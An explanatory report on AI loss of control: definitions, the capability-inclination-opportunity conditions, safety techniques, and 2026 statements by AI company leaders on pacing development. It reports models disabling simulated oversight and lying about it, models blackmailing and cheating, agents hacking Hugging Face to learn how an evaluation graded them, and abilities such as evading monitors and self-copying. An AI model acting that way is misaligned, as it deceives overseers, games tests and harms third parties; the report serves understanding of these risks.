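# AI company leaders on losing control of AI, and how safety techniques could stay ahead of capabilities

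## What losing control of AI means and what safety techniques must do

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about something similar in the early days of computing, before anyone knew how to build such systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by independent experts, it was among the concerns that led the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to sign a public statement in 2023 on the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, issued a call to "pace the frontier", where the frontier is the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*,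 trace that call to a concern that safety work is not keeping up with capabilities, or what the models can do. The corresponding remedy is to have the methods for keeping a model safe ready before the model exists. Exactly what this requires is hard to specify and depends a good deal on how developers build these systems.

### From a trained model to an agent

Developers train a frontier model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a neural network, a very large mathematical function built from layers of simple connected units, and a training procedure sets the strengths of the connections (the model's "weights"). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stages in the second edition of that survey, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In pre-training, the developer feeds the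 network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

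In post-training, developers train the model to do its job. They show it examples of good work and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring process rewards some and penalises others, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned rewards. The scores may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering.

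Training reinforces whatever the scoring process rewards, which can differ from what the developer intended. Researchers call this mismatch goal misspecification. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, without making them right more often. A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the score matches the developer's aim. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to the coin and going to the spot look identical during training, so good training results don't establish what a model will do in a new situation.

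A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when developers use software called scaffolding to connect it to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer's controls. Someone types a goal in ordinary language. The model writes a first step, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result as new input, and the loop repeats, often with no person reading along. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a model that can describe an action cannot necessarily carry it out. The power to act comes from the tools and credentials, so the same model can be harmless in one system and worrying in another. People therefore need to keep the whole system under control, including its passwords.

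### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions and notes almost the same wording in a research agenda that scientists drew up in Singapore in 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), sets a lower threshold: people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording doesn't require the loss to last.

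So two people can disagree about whether loss of control has already happened and both be right by their own definitions. Stix and colleagues address this by dividing loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible; their example is human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a company might lose control of one agent but still be able to cut the power to the building. From here on, this report uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report* and treats lesser cases as possible warnings of loss of control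 in that sense.

People can lose control of AI in two different ways. In the active form, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine their control. Researchers have produced small versions of this in the laboratory. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In the summer of 2026, cases also occurred outside the laboratory. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who describe the case, call it a loss-of-control incident. That fits the looser definitions, but the incident presumably belongs near the bottom of the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

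In the passive form, people hand over important decisions and stop exercising real oversight, even though the system doesn't resist it. They do so because the decisions have become too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because the system has usually been right. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* ties this to "automation bias", the well-documented tendency to rely complacently on automated recommendations. For example, an electricity company might require its engineers to approve each switching decision that an AI system proposes. They could check ten proposals a day, but with ten thousand they would click "approve" without checking. Sienicki and Sienicki write that for approval to mean anything, a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. The engineers would still have the authority, but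 not the time. Competition makes this worse, since a company that insists on careful review may fall behind one that doesn't.

Researchers have studied passive loss of control much less than the active form. It may also happen too gradually for anyone to identify a particular day when control was lost.

Misuse is a different problem from either. When a criminal uses an AI system to write malicious software, the system is under the criminal's control. Bengio and colleagues therefore classify misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". Misuse could still lead to loss of control if someone deliberately instructed a sufficiently capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests, including that person's own.

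### Three conditions

For the active form to happen in earnest, Bengio and colleagues argue, three things would have to be present together: capability, inclination and opportunity.

The system would need to be able to escape control. Relevant abilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving the people overseeing it, recognising when it is being tested, getting around monitors, and copying itself to other computers. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. There may be no fixed answer, because better oversight raises the minimum ability a system would need to defeat it.

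It would also need an inclination (researchers say "propensity") to use those abilities against its overseers. That inclination could come from misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. The usual argument for expecting misalignment to matter is that most goals are harder to achieve reliably when somebody can interfere. A system with the wrong goal and enough skill at planning therefore has a reason to prevent interference, whatever the goal is. This can be true without any malice, since even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off. A known weakness of the mathematical versions of this argument is that some of the main ones wrongly assume that all the ways a model could generalise from its training are equally likely.

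There is also little direct evidence on inclination. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of systems from mid-2025 or earlier and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence points towards the danger but comes from artificial settings and has serious gaps. The rating is not an estimate of how likely loss of control is.

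Finally, people would have to put the system in an environment that permits escape. What matters most is how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid, a bank), what the AI system can reach, and what it is authorised to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has ways to escape that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. Stix and colleagues concentrate on this condition because people can act on it now, without first settling what goes on inside a model. They recommend the old security rule of least privilege, which means giving the system only the permissions it needs for the task. But companies have a commercial reason to grant more, since an agent with more permissions is usually more useful.

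### What each family of safety techniques contributes

In theory, removing any one of the three conditions is enough to block the active form. The main families of safety techniques can be understood as ways to remove one of these conditions without making the model less capable.

Alignment training shapes a model's inclination by rewarding it for trying to do what its developers intend and what is right by human standards. Monitoring limits a model's opportunity to cause harm. People or other AI systems read an agent's actions, and often its chain of thought, so they can stop a harmful step or at least find out about it quickly. Interpretability studies what happens inside a model as it computes. It offers evidence about inclination that does not depend on the model's outward behaviour, which might be good only while someone is watching. Testing puts the model in staged situations before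 release to measure what it can do and what it tends to do, so the developer can judge how strong the other safeguards have to be. All four techniques currently have serious limits.

Alignment and control are separate. Uuk and colleagues write that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable, but that people may also be able to control a misaligned one if the measures around it are strong enough. A developer can therefore argue that a model is safe in two ways: the model is not inclined to cause serious harm, or it could not do so even if it were. The second argument relies on monitoring and tight permissions, and it gets harder to make as capabilities grow. The first doesn't weaken as directly, but it requires developers to know what the model is inclined to do, which they currently have trouble finding out.

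Neither argument does much to address the passive form of losing control. Even an excellent monitor doesn't keep people in control if the engineer who receives its alarms no longer reads them.

### Safeguards before the model

Stated exactly, the "safety first" requirement is that adequate safeguards must exist for each new model before anyone trains or uses it.

The requirement covers "each new model," so passing once is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that safeguards developers evaluated for one configuration, including its tools and permissions, may need revision when that configuration changes. If so, the requirement should also cover an old model that is given new tools or permissions.

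"Uses" has to include use inside the company. Developers can use a model internally before releasing it, and outsiders know little about how they do so. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A rule that applied only at public release would not cover this internal use, nor would it have covered the Hugging Face incident, which took place during an evaluation.

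"Before anyone trains it" is much stricter than "before anyone uses it". Before training, there is no model to test, so a developer can have at most methods that worked on earlier models, a forecast of what the new one will be able to do, and a plan for checking the forecast along the way. The sensible reading is probably that safeguards for the training process must be in place when training starts, and that safeguards for use must be in place and tested on the finished model before use starts. Even this is demanding, because training and use are not fully distinct. An agent in reinforcement learning may already be acting through software.

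The remaining term, "adequate", has to mean good enough for the particular things a system could do in its setting and with its permissions, since it can't sensibly mean perfect.

### The gap between capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a compact way to write down the underlying worry:

G(t) = capability(t) − control capacity(t)

Capability here means the consequential things AI systems can do at time t. Control capacity is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control capacity, the gap between them, G, widens (dG/dt > 0). To claim that AI is improving faster than the means of controlling it is to claim that this gap is widening now.

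Nobody can calculate G, because subtraction needs a common unit and there isn't one for "can find flaws in software" and "has a good monitoring team". Scoring both from 0 to 1 would not help, because the scales would still be unrelated, and the choice of scales and weights would determine how large the gap looked and how fast it seemed to grow. A single total could also hide the most important problem, a complete lack of protection against one kind of failure, which strong protection against nine others does not make up for. Sienicki and Sienicki say they use the formula as shorthand, to keep attention on the relation between the two quantities.

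Even with a proper scale, a widening gap would not by itself prove that control is inadequate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards become inadequate once G reaches 10. Control would still be adequate if the gap grew from 2 to 4 in a year, but it would be inadequate throughout if the gap shrank from 15 to 12. Judging whether control is adequate requires examining what actual systems may do, what would follow if they went wrong, and whether people could step in soon enough. Even inadequate safeguards would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, since the behaviour they were meant to stop may never occur.

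The formula also shows that the complaint is about rates of change, while the remedy sets a level that each model must meet. A developer can satisfy the remedy even if capabilities advance faster than safeguards, provided that it holds each model back until the safeguards catch up. Sienicki and Sienicki make much the same point about control lag, which occurs when consequential changes to a system come faster than people can assess them and respond. They say the lag need not cause a failure if deployment waits.

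However, keeping pace is enough only if the starting position is safe. If G is below the danger line today, the line doesn't move and the gap never grows, G will stay below the line. All three assumptions have to hold, and control capacity can fall even if the model doesn't change, for instance when a developer discovers that the model could tell its safety tests from real use.

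## What the heads of AI companies have said about losing control

The claim that AI is improving faster than people's ability to control it comes surprisingly often from the companies that build AI. Some of their leaders have been saying something similar for more than ten years. In 2026, several of them also said that the industry should have a way to slow down, or should slow down now, even though this would restrict their own business.

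### Warnings before 2026

In 2014 Elon Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. Sam Altman wrote much the same about superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, and that December they helped found OpenAI, which Altman now heads. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a few months later he launched his own AI company, xAI.

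Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement gives no cause, date or remedy, which probably made it easier for competitors to sign together.

After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic wrote that AI systems would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. It wanted governments to move faster and democracies to keep their lead. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, testifying to the US Senate in May 2025, stressed that ill-considered regulations must not slow America's AI efforts.

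### Amodei's essays of January and June 2026

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, also uses the idea of a country of geniuses. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. His first worry is that the country might have goals of its own. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He wrote that AI this capable could be as little as one or two years away, and that AI able to build its next generation by itself might be just as close.

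Amodei rejects two confident answers to the question of whether such a system would choose to take over. The first is that a model trained to follow instructions would have no source of dangerous impulses. He replies that training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. The second is that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He calls this a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. Those who make it assume that a model pursues a single narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

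Amodei makes a weaker claim that doesn't depend on any particular story. He argues that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some destructive. For instance, a model might learn rebellion from science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players. He therefore called misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability, but denied that first principles make it inevitable or even probable.

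Amodei asked for limited rules for the time being, and thought that much stronger action would need better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone had in January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, still found the remedies more worth reading than the warnings.

By June, Amodei thought some of the evidence had arrived. In April, Anthropic had revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed binding rules like those for aircraft. Qualified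 outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed.

He added that serious "autonomy risks" might come not long after the risks to cybersecurity. At some point, "perhaps relatively soon", the most powerful systems might resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes and need even stricter rules, but he didn't want to go further than the evidence supported. The measures he listed mostly concern the release of a finished model, so they would not directly slow the training of the next one.

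### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. Mowshowitz reprints the text and strongly supports it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

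The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that capabilities will then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may need to gain time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone, and nobody has the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. Their one request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development at the frontier.

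The signatories want the ability to slow down. They don't ask any company to slow down now, and they don't propose a speed, a date or a test for deciding when to do so. The CBS News headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* overstates the request. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause".

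The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on LinkedIn headcounts, the signatories make up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Not signing doesn't imply disagreement, and senior people signed in much greater proportion. They include Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the leading names that Mowshowitz lists. xAI is the only large developer he describes as conspicuously missing.

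Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones. OpenAI was more careful about timing and said the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future".

The signatories' comments show that people with quite different views signed the letter. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to avoid slowing while its competitors kept advancing. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, called pacing a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure that might never be necessary,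 but one that nobody could safely invent in the middle of a crisis. The letter therefore shows little more than that many well-informed people want the option of slowing AI development, for different reasons.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the authors had softened the message to get those signatures. He complained that "emerging risks" could refer to models that hack other companies or to machines that replace humanity, and that a reader would probably think of the first. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but thinks it is worth accepting.

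### Altman's remarks in July

Altman told reporters in Washington on 29 July that OpenAI had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", and that the company had helped shape the petition's language, Axios reported. His position had changed considerably since his Senate testimony fourteen months earlier, and the Hugging Face break-in seems to have contributed. He told a podcast that the break-in was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that OpenAI had stopped training the model, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026).

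The reason he gave on the podcast was that society might need time to "harden" around new levels of capability. That worry covers misuse as well as loss of control.

It is unclear how much Altman was committing to. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* reported that he did not commit to mandatory vetting of frontier models, though he thought it important for the federal government to be able to test models with new levels of capability. The two positions are compatible, but it would be difficult to slow an industry by law without some power to inspect what it builds. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as trying to occupy both sides of the divide.

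### Pachocki's essay and dissent among staff

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was blunter than Altman. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) fears that nobody is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. He explains that training produces a system too complex for anyone to describe fully. Because training is so unlike the process that produced human minds, he sees no grounds for assuming that the system will share human principles. He adds that alignment may not improve faster than general intelligence does, and that OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading their chains of thought, is becoming less reliable.

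He gives no probability. Based on internal results, he expects that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If development stays on its present path, the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023.

His central judgement is that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers have to meet shared safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

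Pachocki also says that OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes that is the only way to remain at the frontier, but he stresses that this doesn't make rapid acceleration the right collective choice. The essay came out alongside an OpenAI post on how much research work its agents now do. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Pachocki was therefore asking for a way to slow AI development while his company reported that it was speeding up, and he would presumably answer that this is why a voluntary decision by one company is insufficient.

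Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, drew a different conclusion from much the same facts and resigned publicly on 8 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his accusation that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive, and that it helped people justify pushing ahead.

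Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He said Anthropic is not clearly on track to solve it, although he believes the company is trying its best. In the same week, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

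Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all signed the July letter. So the dissenters and the chief executive agree on a good deal, including that the danger is serious and that competition makes it worse. Coxon disagrees with Amodei about whether a careful company should keep building frontier AI in the meantime.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026), and gave two reasons.

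The first, he wrote, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If nobody restrains this process, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei granted that it did little damage, but argued that the agents were severely misaligned and that only their limited capabilities kept the harm small. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also warned other companies against treating the episode as OpenAI's problem, since similar but milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

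He proposed to start by placing outside evaluators inside the companies and then to seek coordination, first among companies in democracies and later among governments worldwide. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and having outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

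Amodei opposed the pause that others proposed in 2023 but now sees things differently. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in interesting ways, so he thinks extra time would now be useful. This argument is sensible, but it implies, uncomfortably, that slowing down becomes worthwhile only after models have become capable enough to be dangerous.

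Other leaders responded quickly. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other developers, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). After the essay, he publicly backed pacing. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported him saying that pacing would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

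Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, and that meanwhile it should slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period. He offered principles for legislation and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

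On the same day, Altman wrote that superintelligence needs limits on how smart it can get relative to people, and that these limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that he also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Over the year, Amodei went from recommending limited rules in January to compulsory testing in June and slower development in September. His underlying views changed less. In January he already thought that AI was speeding up its own development and that misalignment was a real risk, and in November he still thought that developers could overcome it. He says the evidence changed. By his January standard, strong action required danger that was concrete and imminent. The Hugging Face incident makes the danger fairly concrete. Whether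 it is imminent depends on his estimate of how quickly such agents will improve, which people inside the company are well placed to make. Outsiders have trouble checking that estimate, but the 6 to 12 months he gave end between March and September 2027, and it will then be possible to see whether agents have acquired the abilities he described.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspect that these warnings are a sales pitch. A company that says its technology could endanger humanity is also telling customers and investors that the technology is powerful. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of both.

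Some evidence supports the charge. Anthropic filed draft paperwork for a stock market listing in early June, and The Decoder notes that it released a new model, Claude Fable 5, in the same week as Amodei's policy essay. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model three days before Pachocki called for extreme caution. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". The pacing plan would also benefit the companies now in the lead, and Amodei himself says one advantage of it is that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

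Lobbying is harder to interpret. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. These efforts count against the company's sincerity, but also against the regulatory capture theory, at least for those bills, since a company that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors would have less reason to fight them. The lobbying fits better with a company that wants a reputation for caution without the obligations, or one whose researchers and lobbyists want different things.

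The main reply is that some of the people giving the warnings lost something by doing so, or had nothing to sell. Musk and Altman were worried before OpenAI existed. The 267 anonymous signatories got no publicity from the letter. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he is not wholly disinterested. Anthropic's six-week delay is also a sacrifice, though a small one, and the company gains from looking careful.

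One way to weigh these warnings is to ask how much more likely an executive is to give one if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the executive would give the warning in either case, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10%. If the warning is three times as likely when the danger is real, the odds become 3 to 9 and the chance rises to 25%. A selfish motive pushes the ratio towards 1 but not below it, so even a cynical listener has no reason to conclude from the warnings that AI is safe.

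Warnings deserve more weight when people give something up to make them. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, but he could still be wrong. In companies with thousands of employees, a few would probably resign over a mistaken belief.

Motive also matters much less where outsiders can check the facts. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and had reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so nobody has to trust OpenAI to believe that the break-in happened. Outsiders have also judged the companies' preparations. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which has a position of its own because it published the 2023 call for a pause, gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety in the summer of 2026. The claim that AI is accelerating its own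 development relies much more on the companies' internal figures, so it seems right to make a larger allowance for self-interest there.

### Where the other leaders stand

Several leaders have said less or been less direct. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in a comment with her signature on the July letter that Hassabis has publicly supported the ability to slow down. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed the letter himself. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in late 2025 that he wanted superintelligence to stay within human control, and that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape that control.

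Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the calls for pacing. Axios reported that he wants to give everyone their own "personal superintelligence", which he thinks would keep a few companies and governments from controlling the future. This argument is about who controls AI and doesn't address the worry that nobody will. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter that same day and wrote that society might not be ready for the rate of AI progress.

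Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, rejects the concern more directly. He says any estimate of the chance of catastrophe is a wild guess, but that catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* sets this beside Musk's figure of around 20% and Amodei's of 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the number at 10% to 20% and agrees with LeCun that anyone who offers one is guessing. The figures are not really comparable, because Hubinger's covers the death of all humans within ten years, Amodei's covers a "catastrophic outcome", and other people's include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that everyone survives.

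| Person | View of the danger | Probability or date | Latest position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misaligned agents, and AI that builds its successors too fast to control | 10–25% for a catastrophe; agents able to take over the internet in 6–12 months (September 2026) | Slow down, but do not stop |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Capabilities may outpace society's defences; people must stay in control | None | Supports pacing and limits on superintelligence; keep building smarter AI |
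| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | No developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough | "The next few years" | Voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AGI is riskier than nuclear weapons | About 20% | Agreed with Amodei in September |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the 2023 extinction statement | None | Supports having the ability to slow down |
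| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | AI research may accelerate beyond human control | None | Signed the July letter |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Systems could run away from people | None | Would stop work on such a system (late 2025) |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | A few companies and governments could control AI | None | Against |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Catastrophe is very unlikely | Less likely than nuclear holocaust | Rejects the concern behind it |
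| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Over 10% for human extinction within a decade | Signed the July letter |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | Competition will force companies to cut corners | Many in the field fear extinction by 2030 | Signed the July letter, then resigned |

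## How AI systems speed up the building of their successors

Amodei and Pachocki worry that AI could outrun human control mostly because of a feedback loop inside AI companies. To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code to try it, run experiments, fix bugs, interpret the results and put whatever worked into the next big training run. If a model can do some of this faster than people, the next model arrives sooner or is better than it would have been. The company then gives that model a larger share of the work on its successor.

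This is called recursive self-improvement, though some people keep the term for the endpoint, where an AI system designs and trains its successor without human help. No company has reached that point, but AI systems have taken on more of the work in stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 report behind its call for a way to pause, describes how staff at first wrote all their code by hand, then copied snippets from chatbots from 2023, and from 2025 had agents that could edit whole files. Agents now run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

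Whether a loop like this keeps accelerating depends on how much each new model speeds up research and whether further improvements get harder to find. The most important quantity is therefore how much faster AI progress has become, which most published figures don't measure.

### Code, effort and share of the work

The best-known figures measure how much code AI writes. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic gave higher figures in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed in October and amended on 2 November. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions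 in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter averaged more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two sets of figures may not measure the same things, since Anthropic noted in June that its leaders already put Claude's share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

These figures measure output, and Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI systems may use more lines of code than a person would for the same task, and staff also ask them for tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, cites a trial from early 2025 in which ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI.

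OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had worked less than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay. But the total measures time worked, so an agent that makes no progress for eight hours still adds a day. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but this is hard to interpret because OpenAI has far more computing power than it did in 2025.

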